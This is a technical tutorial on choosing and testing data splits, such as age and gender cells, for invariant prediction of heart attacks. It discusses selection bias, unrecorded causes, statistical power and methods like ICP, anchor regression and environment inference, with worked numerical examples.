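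Missing values also make a feature harder to split on. In *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias*, Ueland, Basnet and colleagues (2026) studied tears of the rotator cuff, the tendons around the shoulder, using records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In one comparison, 66% of patients with tears had a recent BMI on file, against 36% of those without. A team splitting on BMI would have to drop the patients with no recent value or fill one in, and in these data whether the value is missing is related to whether the patient has a tear.

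**Income** has the same timing problem, because a heart attack can end a career. Income from the year before entry is better than current income, though early illness may have reduced that too.

Splitting on **a diagnosis** needs the most care. A diagnosis made after the outcome cannot be used. An earlier one may be acceptable, but whether it is recorded depends partly on the care a patient receives. Weiskopf and colleagues note that patients who see a rheumatologist are more likely to have their gout properly documented. Ueland and colleagues add that doctors often enter a code for a torn rotator cuff before any scan has confirmed it, to justify the scan. A split on such a code would separate people partly by how doctors and insurers behave.

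### When the outcome affects who is in the data

Even age at entry can fail if the outcome influences who enters the dataset. Suppose that the team's records come from hospital admissions. In the general population, people of every age have the same heart attack risks, 20% with high blood pressure and 5% without, and half of each age group has high blood pressure. The hospital admits 90% of people who have a heart attack. Of the others it admits 10% of those under 50 and 50% of those over 50, who come in for many other reasons. Starting from 1,000 people in each combination of age group and blood pressure, the hospital's records show:

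| | Patients under 50 | Patients over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks, high blood pressure | 180 of 260 (69%) | 180 of 580 (31%) |
| Heart attacks, normal blood pressure | 45 of 140 (32%) | 45 of 520 (9%) |
| Share with high blood pressure | 65% | 53% |

Among hospital patients, heart attack risk at a given blood pressure depends heavily on age, and age and blood pressure are related even though they are unrelated in the population. A young patient is quite likely to be there because of a heart attack, and therefore likely to have high blood pressure, while an older patient may be there for another reason, such as a hip problem.

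In epidemiology, a collider is a common effect of two variables, and collider bias is the distortion caused by selecting on it. Joseph Berkson described this bias in hospital patients in 1946. Weiskopf and colleagues show how large it can be with 10,000 imaginary patients in whom gout and rheumatoid arthritis are unrelated. Among the 1,427 who attend a rheumatology clinic, people with gout appear to have only 0.11 times the risk of rheumatoid arthritis.

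Ueland and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in real records. Patients with type 1 diabetes had 1.78 times the odds of a rotator cuff tear when the comparison group could include anyone without a tear. When the study required a shoulder scan, the odds ratio fell to 0.75. About 3% of the patients with tears had type 1 diabetes in both designs, but in the comparison group the share rose from 1% to 4%. The likely explanation is that diabetes causes other painful shoulder problems, which doctors also scan.

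A formula in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) helps to predict how large the distortion will be. Write $A = 1$ for people in the sample, $A = 0$ for people outside it, and $\pi_x$ for the share of people with inputs $x$ who are in it. The formula rearranges to

$$P(Y \mid x, A{=}1) - P(Y \mid x) = (1-\pi_x)\,\big[P(Y \mid x, A{=}1) - P(Y \mid x, A{=}0)\big].$$

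Selection is therefore harmless if the sample includes everyone, or if people inside and outside it have the same risk given their inputs. For people with high blood pressure in the table, the distortion is 49 percentage points among those under age 50 and 11 points among those over 50. The paper itself focuses on predictors available for only some patients, such as the blood test for heart damage that doctors order selectively. A model that requires the test result trains only on people whom doctors chose to test.

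The comparison between age groups would still be valid if the hospital selected people the same way at every age. If it admitted 10% of people without a heart attack in both groups, the risk with high blood pressure would appear to be 69% in both, which is far too high but equally so in each group. *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a different test, which uses several environments to look for unrecorded common causes. Selection that varies between environments produces false alarms in that test, and keeping the selection mechanism fixed removes this source of them.

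Selection alone can also create a spurious feature. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) simulates an outcome from 0 to 3 and an attribute from 1 to 4 that are related only through the rule for including records. The two training environments mostly keep records in which the attribute and the outcome add up to 4. The test environment keeps only those in which the attribute exceeds the outcome by 1. A model that learns to predict low outcomes from high values of the attribute will predict in the wrong direction in the test environment, where high values go with high outcomes.

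Weiskopf and colleagues warn that later adjustment cannot correct this bias when it comes from how people entered the sample. The team should instead choose its sample at entry, for example by taking everyone registered with a group of clinics on a certain date, so that a later heart attack cannot affect who is included. The team also has to follow everyone in the sample, including people who never return.

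### Unrecorded causes

The derivation assumes that the team has recorded every direct cause. If it hasn't, the missing causes become part of $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ may then vary with age. As the first section showed, two groups with different smoking rates can have different risks at the same blood pressure. An unrecorded cause can also make a recorded one appear stronger or weaker than it is.

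Let $Y = X_1 + H + \varepsilon$, where $X_1$ is blood pressure and $H$ is unrecorded physical inactivity. Suppose $H = cX_1$ plus independent noise, with $c = 0.5$ in the youngest quarter and $c = 0$ in the oldest. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ has a slope of $1 + c$, which is 1.5 among the youngest and 1 among the oldest. Blood pressure, the regression's only feature, is a true cause with the same effect at every age, yet it fails the invariance test. A failed test between age groups therefore does not prove that a model relies on a spurious feature.

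Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulate a more extreme case in *When Shift Happens*. An unrecorded cause affects both the input and the outcome, and its average differs between environments. Within each environment the outcome rises with the input, but a regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope. IRM and group DRO gave similar results. The relationship among input, outcome and unrecorded cause is stable, but no method can check this from data that omit the cause. Giving the model summary statistics of the input in each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, recovered the right direction. Adding a proxy for the unrecorded cause improved the predictions further.

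Peters and colleagues prove for linear models that, even when some causes are unrecorded, the recorded direct causes stay invariant if the unrecorded ones have the same distribution in every environment and are unrelated to the recorded ones. If those conditions fail, ICP tends to be cautious. Barring exact coincidences, it selects only direct or indirect causes of the outcome, and it selects none if the environments affect the outcome directly. This caution is reassuring to a team looking for causes, but a team checking a model's robustness may mistake the rejection of every set for evidence against a sound model.

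Other methods tolerate more but assume more about the form of the effect. *Outstrumental Variable Regression* (2026) lets both the inputs and the unrecorded causes vary between environments, and lets each environment have its own baseline. In return, the average effect of the inputs has to be linear and the same everywhere. Anchor regression, which Bühlmann describes, even allows the environments to affect the outcome directly. Let $R = Y - Xb$ be the forecast error of a linear model with weights $b$, all variables having mean zero, and let $\bar R$ be the average of $R$ in a person's cell. The method chooses the weights that minimize

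$$E[(R - \bar R)^2] + \gamma\, E[\bar R^2].$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ more heavily penalizes forecasts that are systematically too high or too low in some cell. The resulting model minimizes the worst-case error over additive shifts that have the same directions as the shifts between cells and are up to about $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large. It does not in general identify causes, but protection against limited shifts may be a more realistic aim than that for a splitting feature like age, which probably affects the outcome directly.

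### When the splitting feature is also an input

Age is an awkward feature to split on because most models of heart disease use it as an input. For models of any form, Peters and colleagues require the outcome's distribution to match between two environments only at input values that occur in both. If the tested set includes age and the environments are the four age quarters, no combination of inputs occurs both among people aged 41 or under and among people over 69. The condition then requires nothing, so every set that includes age passes, whatever the data.

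If every set without age fails, the sets that pass are exactly those with age, and age is their only common member. ICP would therefore identify age as a cause without having compared any two people. The same happens with the heart failure diagnosis in the earlier example if the team includes it as an input. The empty set and blood pressure alone both fail, while both sets with the diagnosis pass, so ICP identifies a consequence of heart attacks as their cause.

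Groups split by age have no ages in common, so in practice a team compares them by assuming a form for the effect of age. One of the two linear tests that Peters and colleagues propose fits a regression to all the environments but one and checks its predictions in the one left out. When the environments are age quarters and the oldest is left out, this tests whether a line fitted to younger people also holds for the oldest. Suppose that the expected severity of heart disease is $(\text{age}-20)^2/100$ for everyone, so that it rises faster at older ages. A line through the values at 40 and 60 predicts 28 at age 80, where the true value is 36. A team using a linear test would conclude that the effect of age is unstable, although one formula describes the whole population. A more flexible curve might fit the younger people better, but the team cannot tell from their data how it should continue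 at older ages.

A wrong form can also make a test accept the wrong inputs. Heinze-Deml and colleagues construct an example in which $X_1$ causes the outcome and $X_2$ is a consequence of it:

$$Y = X_1 + 0.5X_1^2 + \varepsilon, \qquad X_2 = 0.5X_1^2 - X_1 + Y + \eta,$$

with independent normal noise of equal variance. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $X_2 = X_1^2 + \varepsilon + \eta$, so $Y = X_1 + 0.5X_2 + (\varepsilon - \eta)/2$. The remaining noise is independent of both inputs. A linear regression on $X_1$ and $X_2$ therefore fits equally well in every environment, while one on the true cause alone does not, because it misses the curve. The example needs finely tuned numbers, but the general problem does not go away with a better test. Heinze-Deml and colleagues point out that no useful test of this kind is valid without some assumptions about the form of the relationship.

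If the team leaves age out of the inputs, people in different age quarters can have the same values for the remaining inputs, and the test compares them directly. It then checks whether blood pressure, cholesterol and the rest predict heart attacks equally well at every age. A pass is informative because it means the test detected nothing that age adds to these inputs, but a failure may only mean that age predicts heart attacks independently of them.

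Everything said about the empty comparison applies to gender as well, and there the team cannot even extrapolate. A model trained on men sees only one value of the gender column, so the data contain no information about the weight it should have. Cells that combine age and gender recover some of the direct comparisons. The eight cells form 28 pairs, and the number of pairs in which people can have identical inputs depends on which splitting features the tested set includes:

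| Splitting features among the tested inputs | Pairs of cells that allow a direct comparison |
|---|---|
| Neither | 28 |
| Gender only | 12 |
| Age only | 4 |
| Age and gender | 0 |

For example, if age is an input and gender is not, the team can compare men and women within each of the four age quartiles, but cannot compare the quartiles with each other.

A team that wants to keep both features in its model can compare people with the same forecast instead of the same inputs. For example, if men of 45 and women of 75 both have a forecast risk of 10%, the team can check how many in each group had a heart attack. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* makes this comparison by plotting the observed frequency of the outcome against the forecast for each demographic subgroup. In its experiment on a modified income dataset, a competing method left noticeable gaps between the subgroups'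 curves, and the paper's method brought the curves closer together. Matching curves are weaker evidence than invariance given the inputs, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out among people with the same forecast.

### A checklist

1. **Timing.** Could the outcome, or anything that follows from it, have changed the recorded value? If so, reject the feature or use an earlier value. If an early stage of the illness could have changed it, treat the illness as an unrecorded cause.
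2. **Selection.** Could the outcome have affected who is in the data, or whose value is on record? If so, choose the sample again at entry. Otherwise, accept the feature only if the selection works in the same way in every group.
3. **Other routes to the outcome.** Does the feature affect the outcome directly, or vary with a cause that nobody recorded? Age and gender often do. The team can still use them, but should not take a failed test as proof of a spurious feature.
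4. **Overlap.** Is the feature also an input? If so, leave it out of the tested sets, or count only comparisons between cells that share its values.
5. **Variation.** Do the inputs, or the relationships among them, differ between the groups? If not, the split is valid but will reveal little.

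## Cutting age and gender into environments

Age at entry and recorded gender both precede the heart attack, so the team can split on them, as long as it remembers that either may also affect heart disease directly. Turning the two columns into cells takes seven steps:

1. Fix each person's age at entry, and keep it for all later records.
2. List every person once and find the age cut points, without looking at who had a heart attack.
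3. Cross the age groups with gender.
4. Assign each person, with all of that person's records, to one cell.
5. Count the people and the heart attacks in each cell.
6. Merge cells that are too small, by a rule written down in advance.
7. Choose which cells to hold out before fitting any model.

Steps 1 and 4 keep the same person from appearing in both the training and test data. Suppose a woman enters at 55 and returns every year until she is 58. If the team grouped her records by her age at each visit, the cut at 56 would put her first two visits in the second quarter and her last two in the third. A model trained on the second quarter and tested on the third could then do well on her partly because it had already fitted her earlier records.

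This matters more when there are many records per person. The Sleep Heart Health Study, one of three datasets that Wang, He and Katabi (2020) use in *Continuously Indexed Domain Adaptation*, holds about 1,000 half-minute segments of breathing for each of 2,651 people. A thousand segments from one person provide far less information about an age group than data from a thousand people would, so the team should count people, not rows, in step 5. The team should also calculate the cut points over people, because if older people visit more often, quartiles taken over visits will be too high.

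Step 2 does not use outcomes because Peters and colleagues' guarantee covers any function of age, but not a function of the outcome. A team that searched for the cut with the largest difference in risk would raise too many false alarms. With ten cut points and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40% if the tests were independent. Tests at neighbouring cuts share most of their people, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%. Peters and colleagues allow a team to try several groupings if it lowers the significance level to match, here to 0.5% per cut. Steps 5 and 6 use the outcome, but only as a total per cell, and a merging rule fixed in advance leaves little room to pick a convenient split.

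The choice in step 7 affects how a drop in accuracy can be interpreted. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (Bao and Barzilay, 2022) gives two uninteresting reasons a model may fail on held-out data: too few training examples, and an outcome whose frequency differs greatly between the training and held-out data. Holding out an age group can cause both. Suppose 2,000 people are divided by age into four equal groups, with heart attack risks of 1%, 2%, 5% and 12% from youngest to oldest. Holding out the oldest group removes 60 of the 100 heart attacks from the training data and leaves a risk of 2.7% there, compared with 12% in the test data.

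### Crossing age with gender

A gender column with two values has no useful quantiles. In a clinic with 1,200 women coded 0 and 800 men coded 1, the first quartile and the median are both 0 and the third quartile is 1. The only possible cut is between women and men, and it gives unequal groups. A quantile split on age and gender therefore means age quantiles crossed with gender categories. If the clinic's men and women have the same mix of ages, splitting age into quarters gives eight cells, four with 300 women each and four with 200 men each.

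If the women are older on average, the team must decide whether to calculate age quartiles in the pooled sample or within each gender. These invented figures compare the two methods.

| Age quarter | Pooled cuts: ages | Women | Men | Cuts within gender: ages of 300 women | Ages of 200 men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 41 or under | 270 | 230 | 43 or under | 38 or under |
| Second | 42–56 | 280 | 220 | 44–58 | 39–53 |
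| Third | 57–69 | 300 | 200 | 59–71 | 54–66 |
| Oldest | 70 or over | 350 | 150 | 72 or over | 67 or over |

Computing age quartiles separately for each gender keeps the cells equal in size, which helps if one gender is scarce at some ages. But a 68-year-old man is then in the oldest quartile and a 68-year-old woman in the third, so a difference between the oldest men and the oldest women reflects both gender and an age gap of about five years. Computing the quartiles on both genders together avoids this and is the better default. Both methods satisfy the non-descendant rule, because each cell depends only on age and gender.

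Some datasets record further gender categories, often with few people in them. If 24 of the 2,000 people are in a third category, dividing them by age would leave about six per cell. The team can instead keep them as one cell of all ages and report the errors in it without drawing conclusions about invariance. They can still be included in any analysis that splits on age alone. *BEDS-Bench* has the same problem with race, where several groups have too few patients for a partition that includes them all.

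It is safer to keep people with no recorded gender separate. They don't form a gender group, and guessing their gender from other columns would make the cells depend on the inputs in ways that are hard to trace. It also helps to count them and check whether missing gender is correlated with the outcome, as it probably is if, for example, emergency patients often have incomplete forms.

### Quantiles or fixed age bands

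Quantiles put the same number of people in each age group, but the people in a group may not be similar. For example, one clinic has 2,000 patients, many of them students, and its age quartiles are 24, 31 and 43, so the oldest group includes everyone over 43.

| Age quarter | Ages | People | Heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 18–24 | 500 | 0 |
| Second | 25–31 | 500 | 1 |
| Third | 32–43 | 500 | 3 |
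| Oldest | 44–59 | 330 | 10 |
| Oldest | 60–74 | 130 | 13 |
| Oldest | 75–94 | 40 | 8 |

The second quarter spans seven years of age, and the oldest spans 51. About two thirds of the people in the oldest quarter are under 60, but about two thirds of its heart attacks occur among those over 60. The average error in this quarter therefore mostly reflects how the model does on middle-aged people, while the share of heart attacks it catches mostly reflects how it does on older people. Averaging over the whole quarter could also hide a relationship that reverses at 65. The team could split the oldest quarter again at 60, but the resulting cells would be smaller.

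The team chooses the edges of fixed bands in years, such as every ten years, so an edge can have a medical meaning. A cut at 50 roughly separates women before and after menopause, which the quartile at 56 does not. Fixed edges also stay the same across datasets, whereas "the youngest group" can cover very different ages. In one set of tests, Wang, He and Katabi train on the youngest people in each sleep dataset and test on the rest. The training group is aged 44 to 52 in the Sleep Heart Health Study, but 75 to 82 in the Study of Osteoporotic Fractures.

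The drawback of fixed age bands is that they can contain uneven numbers of people. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* uses a single cut, between 75 and 76. That cut would stay the same at another hospital, but in the student clinic it would leave 40 people on one side.

Epidemiologists have argued about such cuts for years. Bennette and Vickers (2012), in *Against quantiles*, call dividing continuous variables into thirds, quarters or fifths "highly problematic". *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* (2010) argues that grouping has an important and probably lasting role. *Assessing the reporting of categorised quantitative variables in observational epidemiological studies* (2017) found grouping in 61% of the articles it examined, usually with four or five groups and rarely with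 a stated reason for the cut points.

That dispute is mainly about replacing a continuous variable with categories in the analysis itself, which discards the differences within each category. Splitting the data into environments doesn't require this, because the model can still use age in years while the quarters serve only as labels. But the labels hide any instability within a quarter, so part of the objection still applies.

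A reasonable compromise is to choose cut points near the quantiles of the first dataset, round them to ages that make medical sense, and publish them in years. Anyone repeating the test on another dataset should use the same ages, even if the groups differ in size, because recomputed quantiles would define different groups.

### Cell counts and statistical power

Suppose 5% of the 2,000 patients have a heart attack, at every age and in both genders. A cell of 300 women then has 15 heart attacks and a cell of 200 men has 10. The team wants to estimate the model's sensitivity, the share of heart attacks it flags in advance. If the true sensitivity is $p$ and a cell has $m$ heart attacks, the estimate's standard error (its typical sampling error) is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. With $p = 0.8$ and $m = 10$, it is 0.13.

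| Split | Heart attacks per cell (women / men) | Standard error of sensitivity (women / men) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender only | 60 / 40 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
| Age halves and gender | 30 / 20 | 0.07 / 0.09 |
| Age quarters and gender | 15 / 10 | 0.10 / 0.13 |
| Age tenths and gender | 6 / 4 | 0.16 / 0.20 |

If the model catches 8 of 10 heart attacks in a cell, an exact 95% confidence interval for the share it catches runs from about 0.44 to 0.97, so the team can't tell an excellent model from one that misses half the cases. In the original sample of 40,000, the same eight cells would each have 200 or 300 heart attacks, and the standard errors would be below 0.03.

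More cells also mean more tests. Both tests that Peters and colleagues propose divide the significance level by the number of environments, so with eight cells each comparison uses a level of 0.6% instead of 5%. Sensitivity in a cell with 10 heart attacks must then differ from sensitivity in the rest of the sample by about 0.36 to be significant, compared with 0.18 when men and women are the only two environments.

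Peters and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between identifiability and power. If each environment $e$ is a mixture of underlying settings $j$,

$$F_e = \sum_j w_j^e F_j,$$

then merging two environments only averages their weights $w_j^e$. A set of inputs that is invariant across the settings remains invariant after the merger, so merging cannot make a stable relationship look unstable. It can hide an unstable one, though, and so shrink the set of causes that ICP is able to find.

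The educational example splits pupils once, at the median distance to college, which favors statistical power. Each group has roughly 2,400 pupils, and the share who earned a degree differed enough between the near and far groups to reject the empty set of inputs.

The same limit applies to methods that penalize instability during training. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) analyzes risk extrapolation (REx), which penalizes the variance of the model's error between environments. With $n$ people in $T$ equally sized environments, chance alone gives each environment's average error a variance of about $\sigma^2 T/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one person's error. Summed over the environments, this is $\sigma^2T^2/n$, while the contribution from real differences grows only in proportion to $T$, so doubling the number of environments doubles the noise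 relative to the signal.

They confirmed this on 50,000 images of coloured digits. As they divided the two original environments into smaller ones, the accuracy of IRM and REx fell, and with 1,024 environments it was close to random guessing (50%). In a simulation with only 2,000 training examples, the best number of groups was four for IRM, eight for REx and two for group DRO, so no single number was best for all three methods, even on one dataset.

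Cells with equal numbers of people can also have different numbers of heart attacks. With the more realistic risks of 1%, 2%, 5% and 12% from youngest to oldest, the women's cells have 3, 6, 15 and 36 heart attacks, and the men's have 2, 4, 10 and 24. If the team requires at least ten heart attacks per cell, the four youngest cells have too few. Merging the two youngest quarters within each gender gives 9 for women and 6 for men, which is still too few. Merging men and women as well gives one cell of 1,000 people under 57 with 15 heart attacks, and leaves five environments in all. The team then can't compare young men with young women, and should report that.

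Which cells to merge depends on which changes the team most wants to detect. Merging neighbouring ages is fairly harmless if relationships change steadily with age. In the earlier example, the slope of the laboratory value $X_2$ fell from 2 to −1 over the four age quarters, and with two age halves least squares still gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.40 among the younger people and −0.29 among the older ones. But if the slopes were 1, −1, −1 and 1, they would cancel within each half and the weight would be zero in both, compared with 0.5 or −0.5 in separate quarters.

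The team could also use published national heart attack rates for each age to place the cut points so that each cell has a similar expected number of heart attacks. This makes the age groups wide among the young and narrow among the old, and the cut points don't depend on the outcomes in the sample.

### Age as a continuous index

Since age has no natural borders, the team might prefer to avoid cuts. The simplest way is to fit a regression that lets an input's weight change with age, for instance by adding the product of age and the laboratory value as another input. A clear effect of the product indicates that the relationship is unstable. This regression uses every patient at once, but it assumes how the weight changes with age. A straight-line term would detect the falling slopes above but miss the ones that fall and rise again.

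*Continuous Invariance Learning* proposes a more flexible method of the same name. It reverses the usual question. Instead of asking whether age helps to predict the outcome once the model's features are known, it asks whether the outcome helps to predict age. If the features are invariant, it shouldn't. Training combines four parts:

1. A network turns a person's inputs $x$ into features $\Phi(x)$, from which a classifier forecasts the outcome $y$.
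2. One function, $h$, estimates the person's age $t$ from the features.
3. Another, $g$, estimates it from the features and the outcome together.
4. The network and classifier minimize the forecast error plus a multiple of the penalty

$$E[(t-h(\Phi(x)))^2] - E[(t-g(\Phi(x),y))^2].$$

Suppose the features put equal numbers of people aged 50 and 70 in one group with a forecast heart attack risk of 10%, but their true risks are 5% and 15%, respectively. Without knowing who had a heart attack, the best guess of age is 60, with a mean squared error of 100. The average age among those who had a heart attack is 65, and knowing the outcome for everyone in the group lowers the error to 97.2, so the penalty is 2.8. If both ages had a true risk of 10%, the penalty would be zero.

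The method compares all the people who had a heart attack with all those who did not, so it never needs an estimate for each age. With 100 heart attacks among 2,000 people, this is an advantage over splitting the data into cells with 10 heart attacks each. However, the method guarantees less than invariance, because the penalty is zero whenever the average age does not depend on the outcome, even if the spread of ages does. The method also assumes that $h$ and $g$ are flexible enough, and that age has no effect on the outcome beyond the invariant features. If age affects heart disease directly, the penalty will push the model away from sound features too.

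Lin, Zhou and colleagues tested the method on insurance fraud, training on customers aged 19 to 49 and testing on those aged 50 to 64. It was 75.0% accurate on the older customers, compared with 73.2% for REx with five-year age bands and 72.8% for ERM. Standard deviations over five runs were between 1.2 and 1.7 points, so the advantage is small. Grouping mattered much more for IRM, which reached 67.3% with five-year bands and 52.1% with the continuous index. Teams that already use IRM therefore have a reason to keep the bands.

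The method of Wang, He and Katabi aims instead to predict the outcome from features that make a person's age hard to recover. An encoder computes the features from each person's inputs and age, a predictor uses them to forecast the outcome, and a discriminator uses them to estimate age. The encoder is trained to reduce the predictor's error and increase the discriminator's. At the optimum of the basic version, the average age is the same for every value of the features, and a second version also equalizes the variance. The discriminator's squared error is smaller for a guess that is 2 years off than for one that is 30 years off, so the method uses the order of ages, which category labels would lose. The method can also handle several variables at once, so gender could be added to age, although equating a difference in gender with some number of years would be arbitrary.

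In the Sleep Heart Health Study, a model trained on people aged 44 to 52 classified sleep stages with 77.4% accuracy in older people. The second version reached 80.6%, while methods that treat age as categories scored between 77.1% and 78.0%. When the training data included people both younger and older than the test group, ordinary training reached 82.4% and the second version 83.7%. Holding out a middle quarter is therefore probably an easier test than holding out the oldest.

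The method needs the inputs of the people in the test group during training, though not their outcomes, so it cannot show how a model would perform on an entirely new group. It also requires the features to have the same distribution at every age, which means the forecasts made from them do too. That may be acceptable for sleep stages, but a model that gives 30-year-olds and 80-year-olds the same average risk of a heart attack is useless. The proof that removing age does not reduce accuracy covers only outcomes that are independent of age.

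### Inferring environments from the data

Other methods use an algorithm to choose the groups. The example in the first section showed that inputs and outcomes alone are not enough for this, so every method adds further information or an assumption.

In *ZIN*, Lin and colleagues add information, in the form of auxiliary variables $Z$ such as time, location or age. The algorithm learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that divides each record among $K$ environments, and trains the model against it:

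$$\min_{\Phi, w}\ \max_{\rho,\, w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(w,\Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(w_k,\Phi)\big].$$

Here $R$ is the average error over all the data, and $R_{\rho^{(k)}}$ is the error weighted by membership in environment $k$. The bracketed term measures how much a classifier $w_k$ fitted only to that environment would improve on the shared classifier $w$. The algorithm searches for the partition with the largest improvements, while the model is trained to find features that leave no improvement to be made.

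The method needs two conditions, and Lin and colleagues prove that it can fail if either is missing. First, once the stable features are known, no grouping by $Z$ may add information about the outcome. Second, for every spurious feature, some grouping by $Z$ must reveal its instability. The first condition excludes any $Z$ that is a direct cause or effect of the outcome, which is a serious obstacle to using age as $Z$ when the outcome is heart disease. The same condition also rules out partitions built from the outcome itself.

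The choice of cuts can matter a lot. On a dataset of house prices, Lin and colleagues trained on houses built from 1900 to 1950 and tested on later ones. IRM with five ten-year bands had an average squared error of 0.446 on the later houses, compared with 0.334 for a learned partition of the same building years. But a learned partition doesn't help if it is based on the wrong variable. Lin and colleagues also trained models to recognize smiles in photographs where smiling was spuriously linked to gender. When the partition was learned from one other attribute of the photographs, accuracy in the worst test case was 47.6%, almost the same as with ERM. With seven attributes it was 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM with groups based on gender.

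Methods without auxiliary variables rely on assumptions about how spurious features behave. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* first trains an ordinary model, then assigns records to environments so that this model violates IRM's requirement as badly as possible, and trains an invariant model on those environments. This works if the first model relies mainly on spurious features. On the usual coloured digits, where colour is spurious, the method reached 67.2% accuracy in Lin and colleagues' tests for *ZIN*. When they made colour the stable feature and shape the spurious one, accuracy fell to 17.8%.

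Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, try to avoid this dependence on the first model. Their network has several output branches, each with its own relationship between inputs and outcome, and each record goes to the branch that predicts it best. Penalties discourage groups that merely separate the two outcomes, and groups in which the current invariant model has unequal error. They then train a model on the groups with IRM, and alternate between the two stages. The design assumes that the outcome is equally frequent in every environment, which is clearly untrue of age groups with heart attack risks from 1% to 12%.

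Bao and Barzilay search for a difficult train-test split instead of a set of training environments. Their algorithm starts with a random split, trains a model on one part, and moves correctly predicted examples out of the test part. It then retrains and repeats until the gap in accuracy between the two parts stops growing, while keeping about 75% of the data for training and the outcome equally frequent in both parts. On a dataset of sentence pairs, a standard language model's accuracy was 79.4% with a random split and 27.8% with the learned one. Such a split can reveal a weakness that nobody suspected. However, the algorithm selects test examples partly because the model gets them wrong, so accuracy on them does not estimate accuracy in any identifiable population.

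*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also splits data by quantile, but uses a model's score. It averages the network's internal features over the examples of each class, scores each example by how much closer it is to its own class's average than to the other class's, and splits the scores at the median. Under certain conditions, the lower half contains more of the examples that contradict a spurious feature. Average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best competing method with the same access to group labels. The method still needs a validation set with known groups to choose the final model. Its environments also depend on the outcome, so they can help train a model that is fairer to rare groups, but ICP's guarantee would not hold for them.

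*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* creates environments by reweighting a single dataset. For a given model, it gives more weight to people with low forecasts, for example by keeping only those below a threshold, and checks whether the average error stays the same at every threshold. The weights depend only on the inputs, so the outcome's distribution given all the inputs never changes. The environments therefore have covariate shift but no conditional shift, and cannot be used to test whether blood pressure predicts heart attacks differently in women over 69. The method also assumes that the noise in the outcome is independent of the causal forecast. A yes-or-no outcome violates this assumption, because even a perfect forecast has a mean squared error of 0.05 among people with a 5% risk and 0.16 among those with a 20% risk.

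## Running the test and reading the results

Once the team has its eight cells, it has to decide which to leave out of training. It could leave out one cell at a time, one age quarter or gender at a time, or everyone above a certain age.

Leaving out one cell, such as women over 69, tests a model on a combination of age and gender missing from its training data, which still include men over 69 and younger women. Leaving out the whole age quarter removes the men over 69 too, so the model has to apply relationships learned from younger people. Leaving out a whole gender shows, for example, how a model fitted to men would do on women. Training on the younger half and testing on the older half is usually the hardest test, and it suits a model that doctors will use on people older than anyone in the training data.

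In the earlier example, the slope of the laboratory value $X_2$ falls from 2 in the youngest quarter to −1 in the oldest. The table shows how much the choice matters in this example. Each mean squared error is measured on the same people, women in the oldest quarter.

| Left out of training | Error in training data | Error on women in the oldest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.93 | 1.34 |
| Women in the oldest quarter | 0.86 | 1.58 |
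| The whole oldest quarter | 0.70 | 2.14 |
| The two oldest quarters | 0.40 | 3.12 |

A model that uses only $X_1$ has an error of 1.00 on these women in every row. Leaving out one cell raises the error least because the training data still includes men of the same age, who have the same slope.

Whichever unit the team chooses, it should leave out each one in turn and repeat every step of model building each time, including any selection of inputs. Medical statisticians call this internal-external cross-validation, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* recommends it over a single split. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* gives the example of a heart failure model that researchers checked this way across 225 English general practices.

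A single held-out group can be misleading. De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation*, combined 14 studies of patients with bleeding around the brain and left out each study in turn. They measured ranking with the c-statistic, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with a poor outcome than to a randomly chosen one with a good outcome. The c-statistic averaged 0.74 but ranged from 0.52, close to guessing, to 0.84.

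### Why a drop in accuracy is not by itself a failure of invariance

*Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* lists differences between groups in the distribution of the inputs, the baseline risk, and how the inputs relate to the outcome. All of these can change a model's performance, but invariance fails only if people with the same inputs have different risks in different groups.

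**The held-out group may be harder to predict.** To check this, the team can train a second model on some members of the group and test it on others. The next table shows the results for the age quarters, again assuming unlimited data.

| Quarter left out | Error in training data | Error in the quarter left out | Error there of a model trained within it | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
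| Second | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Third | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Oldest | 0.70 | 2.14 | 0.50 | 1.64 |

In the third quarter, the error rises from 0.90 to 1.03. A model trained within that quarter does hardly any better, so the rise reflects how hard these people are to predict rather than a failure of the model. In the second quarter, the error falls, but a model trained there would have a much smaller error.

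A large excess shows that the best forecast differs between groups, but not that the model tested is unstable. The model tested on the youngest quarter uses only $X_1$, so it is perfectly stable. The model trained within that quarter does better by using a relationship that fails at other ages.

Training a model only on one group can show that the group is harder to predict, but it can't show why. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes a chest X-ray model that was trained only on women but still detected some conditions, such as a collapsed lung, less well in women than in men. One proposed reason is that breast tissue obscures part of the lung. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) varied the share of women in the training data and found that, for some conditions, models performed better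 on one sex whatever the share. However, the pattern differed between the two datasets it used, which suggests that the cause lies partly in the data rather than in anatomy.

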